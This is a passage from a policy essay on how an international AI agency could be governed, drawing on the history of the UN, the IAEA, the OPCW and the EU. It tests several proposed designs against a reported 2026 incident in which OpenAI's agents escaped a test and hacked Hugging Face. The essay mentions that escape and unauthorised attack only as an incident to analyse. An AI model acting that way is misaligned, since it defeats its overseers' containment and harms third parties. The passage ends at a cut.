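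Closing markets would be least effective against models that anyone can download. Members could ban cloud companies from hosting such a model and businesses from building on it, but people would still share the files. Chinese developers have released many of their best models in this form, and they also have a very large home market.

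## An independent secretariat with state advisory boards among rival powers

If members closed their markets to a developer as soon as an agency reported a refused inspection, the officials who wrote that report would have power over some of the world's largest companies. The Commission's officials already have comparable power over AI developers in the EU, where governments on the AI Board can only advise them. An international agency that copied this arrangement would have an independent secretariat that makes the decisions and boards of member states that only advise it. Governments that distrust one another have set up many secretariats, but they have given almost none of them that much authority.

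### What makes the Commission more than a secretariat

Unlike an ordinary secretariat, the Commission largely controls what governments vote on. With few exceptions, the Council and the European Parliament can pass a law only if the Commission has proposed it, and the Council generally needs unanimity to change a proposal against the Commission's wishes. Governments that wanted weaker rules for AI models would have to ask the Commission to propose them. The UN Secretary-General's nearest equivalent is the right to bring a threat to peace to the Security Council's attention, and the Security Council may ignore it.

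The Commission can also make decisions that bind companies and states, such as fining a developer or ordering a government to recover an illegal subsidy. It can take a member state to the Court of Justice, as it did with Hungary. The heads of the IAEA and the OPCW have neither power.

Governments have little control over commissioners in office. Each member state suggests one, and Parliament approves the Commission as a whole for a five-year term. No government may then instruct or recall its commissioner. Parliament can dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds vote, but it has never done so.

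Giving an AI agency's secretariat the same position makes sense only if three things are true: officials can be neutral between member states, governments will obey decisions on which they only gave advice, and officials know enough and act fast enough to justify letting them decide. A neutral and expert staff would achieve little if the United States or China ignored it, and if the staff favoured one side, obeying it would make things worse.

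### Whether officials can be neutral

The earliest plan for the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, did not include neutral staff. Nine national secretaries, each with staff from their own country, would have taken turns serving its council, according to *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (Hammarskjöld, 1961), a lecture by the UN's second Secretary-General. Eric Drummond, who ran the League's secretariat from 1919, instead hired people who were to serve only the League. They kept out of politics, and their job was to collect the documents, prepare for decisions without suggesting what those should be, and then carry them out.

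The UN Charter kept the rule that staff take no instructions from governments. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China had proposed the rule together. But the Charter also allowed governments to give the Secretary-General political tasks. Hammarskjöld acknowledged that this raised a neutrality problem the League had never faced.

#### The three-headed secretariat

In 1960 the Security Council sent peacekeepers to the newly independent Congo under the direction of Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accused him of using them against the Congo's elected government. On 3 October Khrushchev told the General Assembly that replacing Hammarskjöld would not help, because no single person could act impartially for the capitalist, socialist and neutral countries at once. The United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960) records him conceding that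 the West would have no faith in a Secretary-General from a socialist country, "and that would be understandable". He proposed an executive of three people, one from each group.

Critics replied that three such people would paralyse the UN. Khrushchev answered that the Western powers were no longer strong enough to impose one-sided decisions anyway. Hammarskjöld replied at a press conference the following June that nobody is neutral in their convictions, but that a person of integrity can still act neutrally.

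Hammarskjöld's answer is convincing where the instructions are precise. An official counting the chips in a data centre should get the same number whatever they think of the country that owns it. In the Congo, the instructions left so much open that almost any choice helped one side. A secretariat with the Commission's powers over AI would often be in that position, for instance when deciding which developer to investigate first or whether a risk justified a recall.

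The Soviet Union did not get the three-person executive it wanted at the UN. In July 1961 UN members were promoting a single Secretary-General with five deputies, one always American and one always Soviet, according to a CIA report that month. Hammarskjöld died in an air crash in September. In October Moscow agreed to a single temporary successor who would work with three deputies, none of whom could veto his decisions, according to the press report *Soviet ‘Troika’ Plan Dropped*. The General Assembly elected U Thant of Burma in November. A United Nations history of Thant's term recounts that East and West then made competing demands for senior posts.

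Khrushchev's idea of dividing control of the UN secretariat among rival blocs survived in a weaker form. By custom, the permanent members of the Security Council share out many of the secretariat's top jobs. French nationals have run peacekeeping since 1997, and Chinese nationals have run the economic and social department since 2007. An AI agency would almost certainly have an American and a Chinese deputy head. It could still work, provided that neither deputy can block the head's decisions.

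Officials also remain citizens of countries that can punish them. From January 1953 the US government investigated the loyalty of Americans who worked for the UN. In 2018 China detained Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of the police organisation Interpol, during a visit home, and later imprisoned him for bribery. Whatever the terms of their contract, a Chinese or American inspector would need courage to report a breach by their own country.

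#### The removal of José Bustani

Governments can also remove an official who displeases them. In 2000, the OPCW's member states unanimously reappointed its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, a year before his first term ended. In early 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and called for his resignation. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent inspectors there while Washington was preparing for war.

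A motion of no confidence in Bustani failed in the OPCW's executive council in March 2002. The United States then obtained a special session of all the members, who dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Because abstentions did not count, the votes of about a third of the OPCW's roughly 145 members were enough. The United States paid 22% of the budget and had indicated that it might stop paying, so many delegates probably feared for the organisation.

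Bustani complained to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for dozens of international bodies. In July 2003, when his successor had been in office for a year, the tribunal set the dismissal aside. It held that an organisation cannot leave its head exposed to political pressure in this way, because the independence of international officials protects the organisation as well as the official. It awarded him his lost pay and €50,000 for the harm to his reputation and feelings.

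The tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful but could not undo it. An AI agency could do better by giving its head a single long term, limiting dismissal to a short list of grounds, and requiring a tribunal to confirm those grounds before the head leaves. That requirement would protect the head from a sudden campaign for removal, but not from a large contributor that stops paying.

#### The IAEA and Iran

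Inspectors can lose access to a country even when nobody has shown that they were biased. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board of 35 governments voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations (UN Geneva, 2025). In the resolution, the governments commended the staff's "professional, independent and impartial efforts" (IAEA, 2025). Iran called the resolution political and announced a new enrichment plant the same day (Michigan Public, *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility*, 2025). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month.

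Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites since. The board has responded with further resolutions, all sponsored by the United States, Britain, France and Germany.

| Date | Board's decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 June 2025 | Iran is in breach | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran must comply and account for its enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
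| 10 June 2026 | Iran must declare the uranium and admit inspectors | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | The agency must report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Growing support on the board did not bring inspectors more access. After the November 2025 vote, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The June 2026 resolution, reported in Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026), did not get inspectors in either. Russia and China voted against the September referral to the Security Council, where each can veto any action. They and Iran argued that the referral risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The agency's director general,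 Rafael Grossi, could only ask for access. In October he urged Iran at a Security Council meeting to grant it immediately, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said the September vote had ruined confidence in the agency's "independence, impartiality, and credibility". But governments cast that vote, and one of the governments that sponsored it had bombed the sites. The inspectors' reputation in Tehran now depends partly on what the board does with their reports.

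Iran also has a more practical worry. In November 2026 it told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also stressed that the agency must keep its information confidential, after the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Whatever Iran's motives, other governments would share this concern. An AI agency that knew where China kept its best chips and how it guarded its models would hold information useful to anyone planning to bomb or hack them.

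The IAEA admits that it doesn't know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant at Isfahan is, because inspectors had to cancel their first visit on the day the bombing began. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the four Western sponsors told the board that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. The last good figure, 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, comes from the agency's staff. Governments that disagree about what to do with Iran still use that figure, and their reliance on it is probably the best evidence that staff can measure neutrally.

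Grossi is a candidate to lead the UN, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto him. In a straw poll on 30 November, three of them discouraged his candidacy, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). A government that disliked one of his reports on Iran could easily suggest that he had slanted it to help his candidacy, though the candidacy does not show that he did. An AI agency could avoid this suspicion by barring its head from other international posts for several years.

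### Whether states obey decisions on which they only advised

Governments have at least once seriously discussed giving an international body full control of a dangerous technology. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, President Harry Truman's negotiator, Bernard Baruch, presented an American plan to the UN. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs, license less dangerous work and inspect all countries. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

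Baruch added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. An earlier American report, by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, had relied more on warning. If a country seized the authority's plants, the others would know at once and have time to respond.

The Soviet Union wanted the steps in the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons, and he refused to give up the veto. At the end of December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

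*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that a plan which locks in one country's lead will never look fair to its rivals. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in Hatz's review, add domestic politics and excessive secrecy to the reasons the Baruch Plan failed. They see the years after the Second World War as a rare period when governments took such proposals seriously.

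China could raise the Soviet objection if an AI agency froze development while American companies were ahead. Having neutral staff would not resolve this objection, because the unfairness would be in the rules they applied.

In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an international commission that would periodically inspect declared nuclear plants and send recommendations to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Western governments thought this too weak, and nobody tested whether Stalin meant it. But Moscow was willing at least to discuss inspectors, while it would not discuss punishment by majority vote, and later treaties kept this division between inspection and punishment.

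#### The vote to name the attackers

The OPCW came closer to Baruch's idea in 2018, when its members let staff identify who had used chemical weapons. Until then, its inspectors could establish that chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but not by whom. A joint UN–OPCW team had been identifying those responsible since 2016, and in October 2017 it blamed Syria's government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, and the team closed.

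Britain then called a special session of the OPCW, where no country has a veto. On 27 June 2018 members voted 82 to 24, above the required two-thirds majority, to have the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that the decision went beyond the convention and intruded on the Security Council's powers. That November members rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to have experts review the decision.

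The new investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including one in Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people. They reached these conclusions without a vote by governments. Syria denied them entry and Russia dismissed the findings, but neither left the OPCW. Western governments used the reports to justify sanctions, and members suspended Syria's voting rights, but inspectors got real cooperation from Damascus only after Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024.

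So a majority can override a great power's objections and authorise officials to judge, and the great power may well stay in the organisation. But the country they judge may not obey. It was also easier for Russia to stay because the findings concerned an ally. If an AI secretariat found against OpenAI or DeepSeek, it would be judging a company whose home government regards it as a national asset.

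### What expertise and speed justify

Officials can act much faster than governments. IAEA inspectors have been ready to return to Iran at short notice, but the agency's board, which normally meets every three months, took 15 months after finding a breach to report it to the Security Council. Several new generations of AI models could appear in that time. A secretariat should therefore be able to start a test, ask a question or issue a warning without waiting for a political council.

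Expertise is harder to secure. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) notes that about 70% of people with new doctorates in AI now go into industry, up from about 20% two decades ago. By 2022 companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant models in a Stanford index. An agency would have to hire many of its best testers from the developers they would test, and the leading developers are American and Chinese. Hiring more expert staff may therefore make it harder to persuade a rival that they are neutral. Secondments and cooling-off periods would help a little, as would mixed teams in which former employees never test their old company's models.

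A specialist can find out whether a model helps an untrained person attack a hospital network. But how much of that risk to accept, in return for a model that also helps hospitals defend themselves, is a political question that a government may reasonably want to answer itself. The need for speed supports letting officials impose a short suspension in an emergency, but it is a much weaker argument for letting them make the final decision.

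### Why EU governments accept an advisory role

EU governments can leave decisions on AI models to the Commission because they help set the rules it follows and can challenge its decisions in court. They helped write the AI Act in the Council, including its limits on what the Commission may demand, and they vote on the detailed rules in committees. Any member state can also ask the Court of Justice to annul a Commission decision without showing, as a company must, that the decision affects it.

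Most member states also have little at stake when the Commission questions a leading developer, since nearly all leading developers are American. France, the home of Mistral AI, is the main exception. A recall order against Mistral would be the real test of the advisory role, but the Commission has not issued one.

Large member states have resisted the Commission when its decisions went against them. In 2003 France and Germany were both breaking the EU's limit on budget deficits, and the Commission recommended the next step towards sanctions. In November the finance ministers refused and suspended the procedure. The Court annulled the ministers' conclusions in July 2004, but held that they did not have to adopt the Commission's recommendations. Neither country paid a fine, and in 2005 governments loosened the rules. The Commission could only recommend action on deficits, but it decides by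 itself under the AI Act, so a French government that wanted to protect Mistral would have to win in court.

### What rivals would have instead

In an AI agency without the EU's Council, committees and Court, a government could still fight a decision it disliked. It could refuse entry to inspectors, as Iran has, or stop paying, as the United States largely did at the OPCW in 2026. It could also campaign to remove the head of the secretariat, or it could leave the agency. These methods are crude because they damage all of the agency's work to stop one decision.

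Negotiators could offer milder controls. The IAEA lets a state reject individual inspectors, a right that Iran used in September 2023 to bar several of the most experienced ones. The agency lost knowledge of Iran's plants, but inspections went on. An AI treaty could cap such refusals, so that a country could turn away a suspected spy but not the whole team. The treaty could also give the political council a few days to overturn an order, on the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections.

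The United States and China would probably ask for a veto over any order to their own developers. If they got it, their members of the advisory board would in effect decide what happens to the companies that matter most, and the agency would lose the EU's central feature for those companies. Without a veto, both countries would have strong reason to stay out. It is hard to see what could resolve this except a court that both trusted, and neither has shown much trust in courts that rule on its security.

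### Two arrangements that worked between rivals

The strongest evidence against this pessimism is the High Authority, which began regulating French and West German coal and steel only seven years after the war. Six governments together chose eight of its nine members, and those eight chose the ninth. No country could have more than two members, and none could instruct them. The High Authority could fine steel companies, prohibit cartels and collect its own levy. Its first president was Jean Monnet, the French official who had designed it, and Germans accepted his decisions.

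West Germany gained a good deal from the bargain. The Allies had placed the Ruhr, its main industrial region, under an international authority that bound only Germany and divided the region's coal and steel between home use and export. Under the new treaty, France accepted the same rules as Germany. Because the United States protected both countries, neither had to fear that a bad ruling on steel would leave it defenceless. The United States and China would have no such guarantee if an international agency ruled against one of their AI developers.

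The High Authority needed governments' approval to set production quotas. When cheap oil and imported coal left European mines with huge unsold stocks, it asked governments in 1959 to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have allowed quotas. France and West Germany were among those that refused.

Brazil and Argentina solved the problem of neutrality by having each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear plants, instead of using neutral inspectors. Under military governments in the 1970s, each country had built a secret nuclear programme and suspected the other of wanting a bomb. After both returned to civilian rule, their presidents began visiting each other's secret plants. In 1991 the two countries founded a joint agency, ABACC, to account for all their nuclear material. Most of its inspectors work for their own country's nuclear institutions and serve ABACC when called on. A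 commission with two representatives from each government oversees them, and the post of secretary alternates between the countries every year.

ABACC's inspections work because each country's inspectors have a national interest in checking the other carefully. An Argentine engineer has good reason to look hard at a Brazilian plant, and knows that a Brazilian will soon inspect an Argentine one. The IAEA inspects alongside them, so other countries do not have to take it on trust that Argentina and Brazil aren't colluding. ABACC cannot punish anyone, but if one country seriously breaks the agreement, the other may suspend or end it and inform the UN and the Organization of American States.

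The two countries also had to protect industrial secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to let the IAEA see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, which it said contained unique technology. After months of talks, inspectors agreed to see the pipes and valves around the machines instead, along with measurements of what went in and came out. AI inspectors could similarly measure a data centre's power use and chip activity, or query a model, without copying its weights.

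The parallel with the United States and China is imperfect, because Brazil and Argentina were about equally advanced, neither had a weapon to give up, and their rivalry was already fading. But the United States and the Soviet Union managed something similar during the Cold War without an international secretariat. Under a 1987 treaty that banned their medium-range missiles, each side's inspectors lived beside one of the other's missile factories, in Votkinsk and Utah, until 2001.

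### Which tasks rivals have delegated

The pattern across these bodies is fairly consistent.

| Body | Who measures and inspects | Who judges a breach | Who can punish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Staff | Board of 35 governments | Board can cut off aid, Security Council can impose sanctions |
| OPCW | Staff | Governments, but staff name attackers in Syria | Governments |
| ABACC | Inspectors from the other country | Joint commission and the two governments | Neither, but the other side may suspend the agreement |
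| High Authority | Staff | High Authority, under a court's review | High Authority, for companies |

Rival states have repeatedly let outsiders measure, inspect and report, but have kept the power to judge and sanction for themselves. The exceptions are Western Europe, where the rivals had become allies, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), where a majority of member states gave staff the power to identify who had used chemical weapons, despite Russia's opposition.

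The nuclear test ban treaty explicitly separates technical monitoring from political judgement. Its organisation in Vienna runs about 300 stations that monitor for explosions underground, in the sea and in the air, and sends the data to every state that has signed the treaty. Its staff can report the time and strength of a tremor in North Korea, but only states may decide whether it was a nuclear test. The United States and China both host stations, although neither has ratified the treaty.

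An AI secretariat of this kind could count chips, test models, visit data centres and publish the results, while a political council decided how to respond. Governments could narrow the gap between a report and a judgment by agreeing on precise rules in advance. If a treaty bans unannounced training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and inspectors report an unannounced run of 3 × 10²⁷, the council has little left to judge. Staff would then come close to finding a breach while only reporting facts, which rivals have long let staff do. This would work for computing power and refused inspections, which inspectors can count or record, but much less well for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

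## Current designs for an agency, tested on one incident

Even a secretariat that only measured and reported would need access to American and Chinese data centres. In September 2026 the two governments gave the UN opposing views on whether international control over AI should exist.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his government would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day France chaired the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the meeting that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

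China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked governments to work together and to give development and security equal weight. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes China's position as a call for shared global governance. That call commits China to little until someone proposes inspectors for Chinese laboratories, so the two positions may be closer in practice than they sound. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. A secretariat with the European Commission's powers would not meet either condition.

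In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said that the administration opposed frameworks from international bodies but that American officials were still talking with allies about joint responses to some national security threats (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)).

It made another exception for China in the week of the Security Council meeting. After a three-day summit in Washington, the two governments announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The channel presumably helps each side tell an accident from an attack. It requires no agency, and each government can decide what to share.

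The scientists and executives who addressed the Security Council wanted more. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also asked for fast and accurate incident reporting, two months after the company's agents caused the best-known incident so far. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to assess the most capable models.

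UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked in September for a framework on AI risk with independent oversight. In November he called on countries to develop one within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to that deadline.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

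In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Both companies are American, so the case at first seemed to be a matter for American law.

The EU could take up the incident because OpenAI sells its models in Europe. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, although lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The Commission could then demand documents, test the model and examine its source code. If the tests raised serious concern, it could order OpenAI to reduce the risk. The Commission could do all this without the US government's permission, and no EU government could have stopped it.

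In practice the Commission has only asked questions. By early December it had announced neither a test of the model nor an order.

An order would have been hard to write. Ordering a company to withdraw a product from the market does little about agents that escape from the company's own test. A more useful order would tell OpenAI to isolate its tests better, watch them more closely and stop them sooner. But OpenAI could argue in court that its tests fell under the AI Act's exemption for testing before a model goes on sale.

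Still, the company told the Commission about the break-in, and the Commission could demand access and at least arguably order a change. The same case would have gone very differently under four designs for an international body.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, the same month as the break-in, twenty-nine states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed the organisation and will host it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the other signatories. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, adds Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. The United States did not sign the agreement.

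WAICO is meant more to spread AI than to police it. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, training people, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development. It covers only civilian AI.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared WAICO's stated aims with those of 14 other AI initiatives and laws. It scored how strongly each one emphasised certain principles, then subtracted the total for rights and safety from the total for sovereignty, development and openness. WAICO scored +2, the highest in the sample, and the EU's AI Act scored −2, the lowest. The paper also gave WAICO only one point out of five for formal machinery, but it was written in June, before the WAICO agreement was signed. The agreement has since supplied voting rules, a secretariat and a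 way to raise money.

#### How WAICO would vote

The agreement creates a secretariat and a decision-making council of all members. It sets up no scientific panel or advisory board, though the council may create subsidiary bodies. The council decides by consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, provided at least two-thirds of all members attend.

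If all 29 signatories join, two-thirds is 19.3, so the quorum is 20. Magliveras calculates that any 13 members could carry a decision, but 13 out of 20 is only 65%, so 14 must agree if all 20 vote. Thirteen votes would be enough only if at least one of the 20 abstained, assuming abstentions do not count, as is usual under such rules.

The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, and two members would then make a quorum. Magliveras is right to worry about this, because two governments could set the budget and the rules of procedure before most signatories had joined. Magliveras also warns that one vote could decide for the whole organisation, but that could happen only if the other member abstained, because decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast.

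No member has a veto, so China could be outvoted just as Laos could. If all 29 members voted, ten could block a decision. Ten could also prevent a vote by staying away, because the remaining 19 would be too few to hold one. Russia told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must rest on consensus, yet it signed an agreement under which it can lose a vote. It probably accepted this because WAICO can demand so little of its members.

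#### How WAICO would raise money

Members pay annual dues based on their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The Union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The council can also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay.

WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals if the council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A developer could help to fund the body that writes standards for its products. This conflict of interest would be a greater risk if WAICO, which promotes AI, also began to inspect or supervise it.

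#### What WAICO could have done about the break-in

If the agreement had already been in force in July, nobody at WAICO would have had a right to hear about the break-in. The secretariat would probably have learned of it from the news. It could have written to OpenAI, but OpenAI could have ignored the letter.

If the agents had attacked an Indonesian ministry instead of an American company, Indonesia could have raised the matter in the council. Two-thirds of the members voting could then have adopted guidelines on testing agents safely. Magliveras thinks WAICO could make such guidelines legally binding without a new treaty. But they would bind only its members, and the United States, where OpenAI is based, is not a member.

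### A treaty that gives two governments a veto

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI that would stop companies and governments from building a superintelligence. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

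The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU starts to presume systemic risk. Some existing models exceed that limit, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Models trained before the treaty could stay in use, but developers could give them only limited further training.

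To prevent secret training, the treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At full speed, they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, the threshold for requiring approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for a ban. Someone who stayed just under the chip limit could therefore exceed the approval threshold quickly, but a banned run would take too long to be useful.

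Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes 2.7 × 10²⁵. The draft therefore also restricts research on such algorithms. This is probably its hardest provision to enforce, because people can develop new algorithms without a data centre.

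#### Who would run it

An executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body of permanent staff. Other countries would have no vote on the council but would have to enforce the treaty at home. The council could invite some of them to join its discussions. The EU's member states, which decide on AI laws in Brussels, would at most give advice.

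The head of the technical body would serve a four-year term, renewable once. Because the executive council acts by consensus, both governments would have to agree to recall the head, which is better protection than José Bustani had at the OPCW. But either government could refuse to renew the appointment, so a head who wanted a second term would have a reason to avoid displeasing either one.

Only members of the executive council would pay for the treaty's regular budget. If the United States and China split the cost equally and one of them withheld its share, the body would lose half its income. The agency in the earlier example, with an annual income of €100 million and €70 million in fixed costs, could not then pay its staff.

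The staff would have one emergency power. If delay would create a security risk, the head could change the computing thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

#### What would happen to OpenAI

Under this treaty, OpenAI could almost certainly not have trained the model behind its agents. If it had trained the model before the treaty took effect, whether the rules on training applied would depend on whether the agents escaped during a training run or a test. Developers must report training runs above 10²² operations in advance, with their code and data, and the technical body may monitor them. If the agents escaped during such a run, the body's staff could learn of the problem directly, demand the latest version of the model, and pause that run or every run of the same kind. But if OpenAI was only testing a finished model, the rules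 on training would not require it to report anything.

The American government could veto the pause, but OpenAI's next run would still need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. China could therefore block an American developer's run by refusing to sign, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese developer. This suits MIRI's purpose, since a dispute between the two governments would mean less training, but an American president would find it very hard to accept.

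Under the draft treaty, short-notice inspections need the executive council's approval, and the council decides by consensus. Read literally, the draft would let the United States block an inspection of OpenAI, and let China block an inspection of a Chinese company. The draft partly makes up for this by relying on each government's intelligence services to watch the other.

### An agency built in stages

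In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes building an agency in five phases, which could begin with work governments are already doing. National AI institutes first test the leading models, and then share data and methods. Governments use the results to set common standards at international AI summits. The agency then checks whether countries and companies keep to those standards, at first by reading what companies publish and later by monitoring chips remotely. Inspections of data centres come last.

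Belfield points out that the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to settle its model inspection agreement. At that pace, an agency founded in 2027 would have one in 2040.

The proposal gives the agency no voting rule and no budget. This hardly matters in the early phases, because the institutes are national and governments already pay for them, but it would matter as soon as the agency had to declare that a country was breaking the standards.

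That finding could limit a country's access to the most advanced AI chips. Belfield would back the agency with a second agreement, whose members would export large quantities of these chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. A handful of American allies control the hardest steps in making the chips, so an agreement among a few governments could cover most of the supply. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country could not avoid the restrictions for long by stockpiling them.

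The plan assumes that the leading AI countries already regulate their developers. When Belfield wrote it in September 2024, an American executive order required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, removing a rule the plan relied on. Belfield also expects the agency to include American allies but not China, because of rivalry, Chinese anger over chip controls and fear of espionage.

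#### The break-in at different stages

With only the first two phases in place, OpenAI might have told the American AI institute about the break-in, and that institute might have told its partners in London or Tokyo, but no foreign institute could have insisted on being told. An agency in the fourth phase could have compared OpenAI's conduct with its published safety promises, but only after somebody had disclosed what happened. Inspectors in the fifth phase would mostly check whether anyone had tampered with the chips, but agents can escape from a data centre without any such tampering.

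Only an American regulator could have ordered OpenAI to change its tests. If the regulator did nothing, the agency could find that the United States was not meeting the standards. America's partners would then have to stop sending it chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and could in theory do this, but it depends on the United States for its defence. Withholding chips would work against a country that needs American goodwill, such as a Gulf state with large data centres, but not against the United States, which leads the arrangement.

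### Certifying countries instead of companies

An agency could avoid dealing with OpenAI by judging how well the United States regulates it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose laws and regulators meet common standards. Two of the paper's twelve co-authors worked at Microsoft. National regulators would still do most of the work and bear most of the cost. They might, for instance, require a license for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the MIRI treaty bans training.

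Certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to them. A stricter version would certify only countries that had written these trade restrictions into law. Enforcement would then be automatic unless governments acted together to prevent it.

The proposal keeps foreign officials away from trade secrets. American inspectors would examine American developers, Chinese inspectors would examine Chinese developers, and the organisation would examine the regulators. It would monitor a company directly only if the company's government asked. Trager and colleagues expect mainly smaller states to ask, because those states cannot afford skilled regulators.

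The organisation's board would include countries with leading AI industries, countries without them, technical experts and civil society. It might reserve places for the most advanced countries, as the IAEA's board does. The proposal leaves open whether the organisation would belong to the UN or be an independent non-profit body.

#### Judging the regulator after the break-in

OpenAI would have reported the break-in to an American regulator if American law required it. That regulator could have demanded access and ordered changes. The organisation would have seen only what the United States chose to show when it applied for or renewed its certificate.

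Other countries would then have had to decide whether one bad incident proved that American regulation was inadequate. If a regulator had investigated quickly and tightened the rules, those countries could reasonably have said that the system worked. If nobody had investigated, the organisation could have withdrawn the certificate, and its members would have had to stop importing American AI products. Google and Anthropic would have lost those markets along with OpenAI, regardless of their own records.

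Such a penalty would give American companies a strong reason to ask for a competent regulator at home. But it is so severe that members would hesitate to use it, because many of their own businesses run on American models. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key country left the stricter version, others might follow until little of it remained. A narrower rule that closed markets to one developer at a time would be easier to apply, but the organisation would then have to judge individual companies, which this design tries to avoid.

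### Who could have stopped an order to OpenAI

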